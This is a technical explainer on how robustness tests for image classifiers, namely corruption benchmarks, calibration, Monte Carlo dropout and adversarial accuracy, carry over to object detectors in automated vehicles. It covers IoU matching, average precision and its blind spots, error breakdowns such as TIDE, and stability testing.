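# Extending robustness evaluation from image classification to object detection in automated driving

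## How image classifiers are tested for robustness, and what an object detector does

Robustness evaluation measures how well a trained model performs when its input differs from its training data. The difference can be fog, a dirty lens, an animal that never appeared in the training images, or a change someone made to cause an error. Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, which assign a whole image (or a crop of one) a single label, such as "truck" or "bicycle", from a fixed list.

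A single label for the whole image isn't enough for an automated vehicle to drive on. A street scene may contain thirty road users at once, and the software that plans the vehicle's path needs the type and position of each. An object detector provides this information as a list of objects, each with a box, a label and a confidence score. Some of the existing methods for testing classifiers can also be used to test detectors, but nearly all of these methods assume that an image has one right answer.

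### Two tests for a classifier in a vehicle

*Image classifiers in automated vehicles* (Heindrich, 2020), a master's thesis from Utrecht University, is a good running example because it applies classifier testing methods to cars. Type approval, the official check that a vehicle model must pass before it goes on sale, doesn't suit machine-learning components, because their behaviour can be unstable and nobody can work it out by inspecting their internals. Heindrich proposed a procedure with two tests to address this gap.

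One test measures whether the classifier still labels images correctly in difficult and novel conditions. Each image shows something from a known class, so a correct label exists. The other test uses out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that the training data did not represent. The classifier's confidence should drop far enough on these inputs for other software to set them aside.

The term "out-of-distribution" causes much confusion because its meaning varies between papers, and anyone comparing results has to check which meaning each paper uses. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2023) applies it to images that look different from the training data but have the same class labels, which is close to what Heindrich tests under difficult conditions. The distinction is also unclear in practice, as Heindrich found that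 image transformations could produce both hard familiar images and realistic unfamiliar ones.

Heindrich scored the classifiers on accuracy, separability and the quality of their certainty estimates. Accuracy is the share of images that receive the right label. Separability is how well the certainty score distinguishes familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A common measure of separability is the probability that a randomly drawn familiar image has a higher certainty score than a randomly drawn unfamiliar one, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. One important part of the quality of certainty estimates is usually called calibration, which is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

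The standard calibration measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a bin holds 100 predictions at about 80% confidence and 70 of them are right, the bin's gap is about 0.10. A sample report in Fraunhofer IKS's *Results of the Robustness Evaluation* lists an accuracy of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.04 for a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Accuracy and ECE can vary independently. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for driving.

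A classifier's certainty needs its own test because of how it is computed. The last step of a typical network is the softmax function, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so people read them as probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, sketch a simple two-class case in which the classifier assigns a point far from all the training data to one class with probability 1. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, explain that in a car, high confidence on unfamiliar inputs hides the failure when the vehicle should be switching to a safe fallback mode.

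### Monte Carlo dropout

Heindrich ran the two tests on an ordinary deep convolutional network and on one that used Monte Carlo dropout, a method for improving a network's certainty estimates.

Dropout began as a training trick. At each training step the software sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, which keeps the network from depending too heavily on any few of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the same image through the network $T$ times, with different units missing each time, and average the outputs:

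$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \omega_t)$$

where $\omega_t$ stands for the weights that remain active in pass $t$. Suppose three passes give "truck" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The average is high and the passes agree. If they give 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the average drops to 0.6, and the spread is a warning that a single pass, which might have returned the 0.9, would have concealed. The theoretical part of the paper shows that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that keeps a distribution over possible functions instead of settling on one. That gives some justification for reading the spread as uncertainty.

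The method needs no retraining if the network was trained with dropout, but it requires $T$ passes instead of one. Although the passes can run in parallel, a car has limited computing power and must respond in real time. Nitsch and colleagues therefore proposed a detection method that adds no computation at run time.

The most useful result in Heindrich's thesis is that the Monte Carlo dropout network generalised better than the plain one, a difference that a traditional test set had not revealed. Two models can perform similarly on ordinary images but differently on hard ones, so their accuracy on ordinary images does not show which is more robust. Heindrich also concluded that the tests could expose weaknesses serious enough to make a classifier unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that *Image classifiers in automated vehicles* could eventually contribute to acceptance criteria for type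 approval.

Monte Carlo dropout beat one plain network, but that result doesn't make it the method of choice. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) compared it with ensembling, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, and ensembling consistently gave more reliable uncertainty estimates. It is also unclear how to use dropout on a detector, because each pass returns a list of boxes and the lists may not match. *Uncertainty Estimation for Object Detection* (Beckersjürgen, 2019) examines this problem.

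### Corruption benchmarks

Heindrich's test on difficult images belongs to a line of work whose standard reference is ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this benchmark, which uses algorithms to simulate degradations, called corruptions, in the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The 15 corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles degradations absent from its training data.

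Fog at severity 5 is much harder than a change in brightness, so averaging raw errors would let the hardest corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference network, AlexNet, an early deep classifier. For classifier $f$ and corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$:

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

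The mean over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much stronger network, has an mCE of 76.7%. Its value for fog is 66%, so it makes about two thirds as many errors in fog as AlexNet. SqueezeNet makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (41.8% against 43.5%) but does worse on corrupted ones, with an mCE of 104.4%.

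A network can have a low mCE because it makes few errors on clean images or because corruption adds few errors. For example, a network whose error rises from 10% on clean images to 40% on corrupted ones still makes fewer errors under corruption than one whose error rises from 30% to 42%, but its error has increased by 30 percentage points rather than 12. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which replaces each error rate with its increase over the clean error. On that measure they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks did better on corruptions such as fog mainly because they were more accurate overall. For a vehicle, the absolute error matters more, because safety depends on how often the network is wrong in the conditions it is driving in. The relative mCE is still useful because it shows how much the error on clean images underestimates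 the error on corrupted ones.

The same paper introduced ImageNet-P, which is closer to video. It turns each image into a sequence of more than 30 frames with a tiny change at each step, such as shifting the picture sideways by one pixel. The paper defines the flip probability as how often the predicted label changes between neighbouring frames. This should be near zero for a stable classifier, but the networks of the time were surprisingly unstable.

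Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on huge collections of web images, which already contain blurred, noisy and foggy pictures. They tested 58 models, whose scores on ImageNet-C clustered at a high level. Their replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and the models' scores on these differ widely. The argument is convincing, but it matters less to a vehicle tester than to a researcher. The tester should be pleased if a network trained on plenty of fog does well in fog, but should not take that score as evidence about conditions missing from the training data.

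*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C, the highest level, because the degradation often hides the object. If nobody could recognise the object, a wrong label is little evidence of poor robustness. A classification benchmark can drop that severity, but in a street scene the same fog hides some objects and leaves others visible.

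### Adversarial tests and certified bounds

Corruption benchmarks measure a classifier's average performance over conditions chosen independently of that classifier. Adversarial testing is a search for the worst case. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually too small for a person to notice, chosen to cause an error.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, run a public leaderboard for such tests. The central quantity is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation:

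$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \delta \in \Delta\bigr]$$

The set $\Delta$ of allowed perturbations is the attacker's budget. A common choice on ImageNet lets each pixel value change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so testers attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors.

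A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of classifiers under two attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. A Wide ResNet keeps 48.4% accuracy under projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes an image step by step to increase the model's loss, but only 42.4% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses as its standard, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. One of the four works without access to the model's internals.

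RobustBench also restricts which models may enter, to keep out defences that disrupt the attacks without making the model more robust. A model must give useful gradients, contain no optimisation loop at run time, and always return the same output for the same input. The last condition would exclude Heindrich's Monte Carlo dropout classifier, whose passes are random by design. This makes it harder for a tester to get both good uncertainty estimates and a standard adversarial score.

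Training a network to resist attacks lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust models on the RobustBench lists with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under attack, and their clean accuracy is 8.5 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same architecture. Croce and colleagues also found that robust models tend to be underconfident, which hurts their calibration. Making a model more resistant to attack can therefore worsen the properties that Heindrich measured, and a test that reports only one of them misses some of the losses.

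A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee on how far an output can change under every perturbation within a stated limit. For a classifier, it proves that the label stays the same. The share of images that are correctly labelled and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. If 47% of images are still correctly labelled after attacks and 30% are correctly labelled with a proof, robust accuracy is between 30% and 47%. Croce and colleagues leave certificates off their leaderboard because the lower bounds often fall far below the true value, especially for networks that weren't trained for certification. Randomized smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote, is one way to obtain a certificate for a large network.

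### How a detector turns an image into a list

A detector has a classifier's job and several others on top. The details differ between designs, but a typical camera detector goes through these steps:

1. A backbone network, often the same kind of network that serves as a classifier, converts the pixels into a grid of numerical features.
2. The detector generates candidate boxes all over the image. One-stage detectors such as YOLO do this and the labelling in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might hold an object and then examine each one.
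3. Every candidate receives a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
4. The software discards candidates whose score falls below a confidence threshold.
5. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates among those that remain.

YOLOv3, a widely used version of YOLO, predicts 10,647 candidate boxes for an image of 416 by 416 pixels. It lays three grids over the image, with 13, 26 and 52 cells a side, and predicts three boxes per cell. Almost all of the boxes cover road, sky or buildings and should score close to zero.

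The engineer chooses the confidence threshold, and a threshold high enough to remove a mistake can also remove useful information. Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021), in *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*, show a street image in which YOLOv3 labels a pedestrian as a cyclist with a confidence of 0.1185. A threshold of 0.25 would remove that wrong label, but the pedestrian would then be missing from the list of detections unless another candidate box covered the same person. This is probably worse for the planner than having the pedestrian mislabeled.

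Detectors usually produce several candidate boxes for the same object, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the most confident box still left. This works well for a lone car, but the boxes of two people walking shoulder to shoulder can overlap so much that the procedure may delete one as a duplicate. Some newer designs, such as the DETR family, learn to produce one box per object and mostly do without this step.

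### Scoring a list of boxes

To score a detector, the tester compares its output with the ground truth, the objects that human annotators have marked in the image. Since no predicted box will coincide with an annotated one to the pixel, the comparison needs a measure of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

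Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and it is stricter than it looks. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 50 pixels, half of each box overlaps the other, but the IoU is only one third, because the boxes share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000.

Before counting anything, the tester applies a matching rule that pairs predictions with annotated objects. A common rule accepts a pair if the labels agree and the IoU is at least 0.5. A predicted box with a partner is a true positive (TP), a predicted box without one is a false positive (FP), and an annotated object that no prediction matched is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

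$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reported. Accuracy has no good counterpart in object detection because it requires a count of true negatives, and there is no natural way to count the places where a detector correctly reported nothing. Khandal and Vidyarthi nevertheless report a misclassification error for YOLOv3 that includes true negatives in the denominator. It is 14% on clean images and about 27% on degraded ones. The increase is informative, but the individual percentages are hard to interpret.

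Both ratios depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) takes the dependence out by covering the whole range of thresholds. Suppose the images contain three pedestrians and a detector returns four pedestrian boxes. Going down the list from the most confident:

| Confidence | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.50 | 0.33 |
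| 0.60 | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.50 | 0.67 |

AP is the area under the curve that plots precision $p$ against recall $r$. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values over all $K$ classes:

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr \qquad\qquad \text{mAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{AP}_k$$

In the example, precision is 1.00 over the first third of the recall range and 0.67 over the second. It counts as 0 over the last third because the detector never found the third pedestrian. The AP is the average of these three values, about 0.56.

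Detection papers report mAP, which summarises performance across all thresholds, whereas a vehicle runs its detector at only one. At a threshold of 0.9, the detector above raises no false alarms but misses two of the three pedestrians. At 0.5, it misses one and raises one false alarm. Its AP is 0.56 whichever threshold the vehicle uses. mAP also gives every class the same weight, so a good score on trams can offset a poor one on cyclists.

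### Where the detector sits in the vehicle

Cameras produce raw data many times a second, as do radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) in many vehicles. Detectors turn the data into lists of objects. Other software merges the lists from different sensors (fusion) and links each object's detections across frames into a track. A prediction module estimates where each object will go next. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the controller steers and brakes. In some systems, a separate classifier also examines the part of the image inside a detected object's box, for instance to read a traffic sign.

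Khandal and Vidyarthi distinguish a detector's wrong labels from its wrong boxes, and both kinds of error pass down this chain to the planner. A pedestrian labelled as a cyclist may be forecast to move at cycling speed. A box of the wrong size can distort the estimate of how far away the object is. In one of their images, YOLOv3 draws too large a box around the nearest car and misses the motorcycle next to it, which they attribute to the oversized box. If the network had only needed to label the image, "car" would have counted as fully correct.

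Researchers have already adapted some robustness tests for classifiers to object detectors. Khandal and Vidyarthi modified the mean corruption error to use mAP instead of the error rate. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested 61 detectors on a set of corruptions that includes the 15 from ImageNet-C. It also cautions that findings about classifiers may not hold for other vision tasks, because architectures and training objectives differ. The scoring differs as well. Each classifier test in the table below relies on an assumption that does not hold for street scenes.

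| Classifier test | What it assumes | What breaks in a street scene |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on an ordinary test set | One object and one label per image | Missed objects, invented objects and misplaced boxes have no place in the count |
| Corruption benchmark (ImageNet-C, Heindrich's difficult images) | One object, which stays recognisable at the chosen severity | The same fog leaves a near car plain and hides a distant pedestrian, while the ground truth still lists both |
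| Separability of unfamiliar inputs | The whole image is either familiar or unfamiliar | An unknown object stands in a familiar street, and the detector may return no box for it, so there is no score to separate |
| Calibration | One confidence score per image and one right answer | The score covers a box as well as a label, and a missed object has no score at all |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Every pass scores the same list of classes | Each pass returns its own list of boxes, which the tester must pair up before averaging |
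| Adversarial robust accuracy | An attack succeeds when the one label changes | An attack can delete, invent, move or relabel an object, and each needs its own count |
| Certified bound | The output is one label from a fixed list | The number of boxes and their coordinates can change too, so the guarantee must cover more than a label |
| Flip probability (ImageNet-P) | One frame at a time, with the same object in every frame | Objects enter, leave and pass behind each other, so the tester must first establish which detections belong to the same object |
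| Any of these tests on camera images alone | One sensor supplies all the data | Real fog affects camera and LiDAR together, and a fault in one sensor may or may not survive fusion |
| Any of these tests on ready-made crops | Someone has already framed the object correctly | The detector cuts the crop, so a misplaced box passes half a traffic sign to the classifier and a missed sign passes nothing |

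## Deciding when a detector's output counts as correct

A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a detector can miss a car, call it a bus, put its box in the wrong place, report it twice, or report a car where the road is empty. Before testers can measure how much fog or a dirty lens worsens detection, they need rules for counting these errors. Different rules can change the same detector's score by tens of points.

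### Matching, step by step

To score one image, an evaluation program typically does the following:

1. It drops predictions below a chosen confidence, or keeps them all if it is computing average precision (AP).
2. It computes the IoU of every remaining prediction with every annotated object.
3. It rules out pairs with too little overlap or with different labels.
4. From the pairs that are left, it selects partners so that no object and no prediction has more than one.
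5. It counts the true positives, false positives and false negatives.

Evaluators differ in how they match predictions to objects. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) matches predictions in order of confidence, starting with the highest. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) matches each object with the eligible prediction that overlaps it most. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best set of pairs for the whole image, then discards pairs with too little overlap.

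The difference matters in crowds. Suppose pedestrians A and B stand close together. Their boxes are 100 pixels wide and equally tall, and B's box starts 50 pixels to the right of A's. The detector returns two boxes of the same size:

| | IoU with A | IoU with B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 (confidence 0.9) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Box 2 (confidence 0.8) | 0.67 | 0.18 |

If the evaluator matches boxes in order of confidence, it pairs box 1 with pedestrian A, the pedestrian that box overlaps most. Only pedestrian B is left for box 2, and their overlap of 0.18 is too low to count as a match. The result is one true positive, one false positive and one missed pedestrian, so precision and recall are both 0.5. Matching in order of overlap or with the Hungarian algorithm pairs box 2 with A and box 1 with B. This gives two true positives and no errors, so precision and recall are both 1.0 for the same detector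 output.

None of these rules is wrong, but scores from different evaluators aren't comparable until someone has checked how each evaluator matches boxes to objects. A paper's description may not make the rule clear. Bolya and colleagues choose by overlap when they explain how to compute mAP, but they define a duplicate as a box whose object was matched to a higher-scoring box instead.

### How much overlap is enough

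The same error in pixels costs a small box far more than a large one. If a predicted box has the right size but sits $s$ pixels too far to one side, and the object's box is $w$ pixels wide, the height cancels out:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w - s}{w + s}$$

Shifting a 100 by 50 pixel box horizontally by 5 pixels gives an IoU of 95/105, or about 0.90. The same shift gives a 20 by 10 pixel box an IoU of 15/25, or 0.60. Both boxes count as correct at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.75, the large box still does, but the small one produces two errors, a false positive and a missed object. At 0.9, the small box can be off by only about one pixel, an error a human annotator can easily make.

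Treating the small box more strictly makes some sense. If both boxes show the same 4-metre-long car from the side, the 5 pixels correspond to 20 centimetres for the near car and 1 metre for the distant one.

Bolya and colleagues measured how strongly the threshold affects the score. They took the output of Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and changed only the IoU threshold:

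| IoU threshold | AP (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.7 |
| 0.6 | 57.1 |
| 0.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.8 | 36.1 |
| 0.9 | 12.0 |

COCO's main score averages mAP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Papers often call this average "AP" or "mAP", and write AP50 for the score at 0.5 alone. A tester who compares one paper's AP50 with another's average will see a large difference unrelated to robustness. The average also depends heavily on how precisely the boxes fit. That suits a robot arm, but a vehicle tester may care more about whether the detector detected the pedestrian at all.

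Any fixed threshold makes a robustness test overreact to small changes that cross it and miss large changes that don't. *Maximum Matching Accuracy* (2026) criticises this weakness in metrics for image segmentation, where the model outlines each object instead of boxing it. Suppose light fog lowers a box's IoU from 0.52 to 0.48. At a threshold of 0.5, that box no longer counts as correct. If the fog lowers another box's IoU from 0.95 to 0.55, the score doesn't change, although the box fits much worse. Reporting the average IoU of the matched boxes next to AP50 would reveal the change.

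### What average precision leaves out

AP depends on how predictions rank by confidence, not on the confidence values, as *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) illustrates. This is a serious problem for robustness testing. Suppose a detector finds all three pedestrians in a clear scene with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and raises no false alarms. Fog then halves the confidences to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.3. The ranking is unchanged, so AP is 1.0 in both conditions. But a vehicle that ignores detections with confidence below 0.5 would register all three pedestrians in clear weather and none in fog.

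A false positive can also leave the score unchanged. Evaluators usually smooth the precision-recall curve by replacing the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or any higher one. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten objects and ten predictions, one of them false. If the false prediction has the highest confidence, the smoothed precision is 0.9 up to a recall of 0.9, and AP is 0.81. If it has the lowest confidence, AP is 0.90, the same as without the false prediction.

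A detector can therefore add low-confidence guesses without lowering its score, and occasionally one will match an object and raise it. Jena and colleagues call this hedging. They studied segmentation models, but AP works the same way for boxes. When they replaced one network's non-maximum suppression with a softer version that keeps more overlapping outputs, the change added 5 true positives and 286 false positives, and these additions did not lower AP. In a clearer example from *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018), a detector reports a single object repeatedly with perfect boxes and full confidence, and its mAP stays at 100% however many duplicates it adds.

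The remedy is to report precision and recall at the confidence threshold that the vehicle will use. The apple study reports these alongside AP, because a picking robot also has to run at one threshold. For a robustness test, the threshold should stay the same in clear and degraded conditions. If the tester picks the best threshold for each condition, the fog in the example above will again appear harmless.

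### Which objects count, and how to average them

Small objects account for many of the misses in street scenes, which an overall score can hide, so testers also group objects by size. Bolya and colleagues use fixed pixel areas: objects below 16 by 16 pixels are extra small, those up to 32 by 32 are small, and those up to 96 by 96 are medium. On this scale, the 20 by 10 box is extra small and the 100 by 50 box is medium. *Underwater Object Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a tool that instead ranks objects within each class and calls the smallest 10% extra small, so an extra-small truck may cover more pixels than a medium pedestrian. Fixed areas are probably more useful for testing a vehicle's detector because they reflect how many pixels it had for each object, but readers can interpret them only if the report also states the camera's resolution.

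Partly hidden objects also need a rule. If only a pedestrian's shoulder shows behind a van, the tester can count the pedestrian, leave them out or score such cases as a separate group. A tester who leaves the pedestrian out must also ignore any detection of them, so that the detector doesn't receive a false positive for finding them.

Annotations can also be wrong. Bolya and colleagues inspected Mask R-CNN's most confident mistakes on COCO and found that bad annotations caused 30 of the top 100 localisation errors and 50 of the top 100 background errors. Some annotations had oversized boxes or missed objects, while other cases were ambiguous, such as whether a mannequin or a reflection counts as a person. The same question arises on streets with shop windows and advertisements. If a serious failure could decide a test's outcome, someone should look at the image before counting the error against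 the detector.

The choice of classes also affects the score. If an evaluation merges cars and vans into one class, mistaking one for the other counts as a correct detection. That is reasonable if the planner treats the two alike. Merging pedestrians and cyclists is riskier because it hides misclassifications that cause errors in the prediction module.

The last choice is what to average over. Suppose a test set contains 900 cars and 100 cyclists, and a detector finds 95% of the cars and half of the cyclists. Its recall is 90.5% averaged over objects, but 72.5% averaged over classes. Averaging over images gives a different result again. If the detector finds the only car in one image and 10 of 20 pedestrians in another, its mean recall per image is 75%, although it found only 11 of the 21 objects, or 52%. Images of quiet roads raise a per-image average. An average over objects gives busy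 junctions more influence, but it still counts a pedestrian in the vehicle's path the same as one on the far pavement. Weighting objects by danger belongs in the acceptance decision.

The same metric name can refer to different formulas. *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026) defines "Average Precision" as $TP/(TP+FN+FP)$ and averages it over images. In the earlier example with three pedestrians and four predicted boxes, this formula gives 2/5, or 0.40, whereas the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.56.

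### Separating missed objects from wrong labels

A detector may miss a cyclist or label one as a pedestrian. These failures have different remedies, but mAP falls in both cases. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) proposed two measures to distinguish between them.

One is AP with all classes merged into a single class, which they write as $\text{AP}_\text{loc}$. A box on a cyclist counts as correct whatever its label, so the measure reflects whether the detector notices that something is there. The other is the classification success ratio (CSR). For each annotated object, the evaluator takes the most confident detection with enough overlap and checks its label. The number of correct labels is then divided by the number of all annotated objects:

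$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C} TP_c}{N_{GT}}$$

Here $TP_c$ is the number of objects of class $c$ that the detector both located and labelled correctly, $C$ is the number of classes, and $N_{GT}$ is the number of annotated objects.

Winter and colleagues present the CSR as independent of localisation failures, but the denominator contradicts this. Take ten objects, of which the detector misses three and locates seven. It labels six of the seven correctly. The CSR is 6/10, although the detector made only one labelling mistake. Its label accuracy among the objects it located is 6/7, or about 0.86. Very different detectors can reach the same CSR:

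| Result on ten objects | CSR | Share located | Label accuracy among located objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 missed, 1 mislabelled | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 4 missed, 0 mislabelled | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0 missed, 4 mislabelled | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The CSR is the product of the other two numbers (7/10 × 6/7 = 6/10). It is a good measure of how many objects the detector got right, and Winter and colleagues note that it is mathematically equivalent to recall over all objects. But the CSR alone can't show whether labelling got worse. Reporting the two factors separately solves this and requires no extra data.

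Even the equivalence with recall holds only if the detector gives each object one label. Suppose it reports the same car as a truck with confidence 0.6 and as a car with confidence 0.5. Ordinary matching pairs boxes and objects within each class, so the "car" box counts as a true positive. The CSR rule uses only the more confident "truck" box and counts a failure.

Merged-class AP has a related weakness. Non-maximum suppression usually works within each class, so it keeps both the "truck" box and the "car" box. When the evaluator merges the classes, one box becomes a duplicate, so a labelling problem can lower the location score. Merged-class AP also falls when the detector misses objects and when it reports objects that don't exist. Without false positives, the first detector in the table has a merged-class AP of 0.70. High-confidence false positives would lower that value even if the detector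 still located the same seven objects.

The two measures are still more informative than mAP alone. One attack in the benchmark, designed to change labels, lowered YOLOv3's CSR by 51.0% and its merged-class AP by 19.5%. The gap suggests that the attack harmed labelling most, but label accuracy among located objects would have shown this directly.

Jena and colleagues offer another option, the naming error. The evaluator matches boxes to objects by overlap alone, then divides the number of mismatched labels by the number of annotated objects. In the example with one wrong label among ten objects, the naming error is 0.1. Unlike the CSR, it counts every wrongly labelled box on an object, so it also reveals hedging between classes. Missed objects don't add to the naming error, so a detector that returns no boxes gets a perfect score of zero.

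### How TIDE breaks down the errors

Two detectors can have the same mAP and be dangerous in different ways. Suppose a test contains ten pedestrians. One detector finds five of them and makes no false detections, so its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, and its AP is 0.5. Another finds all ten but also makes ten false detections, each with a higher confidence than any correct one. Its smoothed precision is 10/20 at every recall level, so its AP is also 0.5. A vehicle using the first detector could hit a pedestrian it missed, while one using the second would keep braking for pedestrians who aren't there.

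TIDE, the toolkit that Bolya and colleagues built, sorts such errors into six types. It uses two IoU thresholds, 0.5 for a good match and 0.1 for any meaningful contact with an object:

| Error | Definition | How TIDE repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Corrects the label |
| Localisation | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the same class | Moves the box onto the object |
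| Classification and localisation | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | Deletes the box |
| Duplicate | Good match, but a higher-scoring box already has the object | Deletes the box |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | Deletes the box |
| Missed object | An undetected object that no classification or localisation error explains | Removes the object from the total |

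If a 20-pixel-wide box is 8 pixels off, its IoU is 0.43, which is too low to match under the ordinary method. That method would therefore count a false positive and a miss, whereas TIDE counts a single localisation error.

To find out how much each type matters, TIDE repairs all errors of that type, leaves the rest alone and recomputes the score:

$$\Delta\text{AP}_o = \text{AP}_o - \text{AP}$$

where $\text{AP}_o$ is the score after repair $o$. For the detector that finds only five pedestrians, removing the missed ones from the total raises AP from 0.5 to 1. For the one with the phantoms, deleting the background detections does the same. The two detectors now look as different as they are.

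In Bolya and colleagues' analysis of Mask R-CNN's segmentation results, adding a component that adjusts confidence according to the expected quality of the outline barely changed AP50, which rose from 58.1 to 58.3. However, localisation error fell from 9.3 to 7.8 points, while classification errors rose from 3.1 to 3.6, background errors from 4.5 to 5.1, and missed objects from 7.5 to 7.8. Whether this is an improvement depends on which errors matter most for the vehicle.

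TIDE applies each repair separately to the detector's original output because making repairs one after another, as an older method does, exaggerates the errors repaired last. Removing false positives raises precision more when few others are left. As a result of repairing errors separately, TIDE's numbers don't sum to 100. For Mask R-CNN, the AP50 of 58.1, the 15.9 points gained by repairing all false positives and the 17.8 gained by repairing all false negatives total 91.8. Testers can compare the sizes of the errors but can't treat them as shares of a whole.

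The breakdown describes what went wrong in the output, not which part of the network caused it. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that TIDE's localisation errors mostly come from the part of the detector that classifies boxes. This can happen when the network generates a well-placed box but gives a worse one a higher score. Retraining only the part that positions boxes may therefore leave the cause of these errors in place. TIDE also weights errors by their effect on AP, so, like AP, it is insensitive to low-scoring false positives. It is useful to also count each type of error at the vehicle's own threshold.

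### Stability is not correctness

All the measures so far compare the detector's output with ground truth, but many robustness tests compare it with the output on the clean image instead. A draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines stability as an AI system's ability to "produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". It treats performance, meaning how correct the outputs are, as a separate property. An earlier draft for another part of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2022) makes stability a matter of degree, which suits detectors better because a list of boxes almost never stays identical to the pixel.

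Stability tests need no annotations, so a manufacturer could run them on millions of unlabelled images. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) pastes an extra object into a street image and checks whether the detector still reports everything else as before. If a parked car disappears from the output because a dog was added elsewhere in the image, the detector has made an error.

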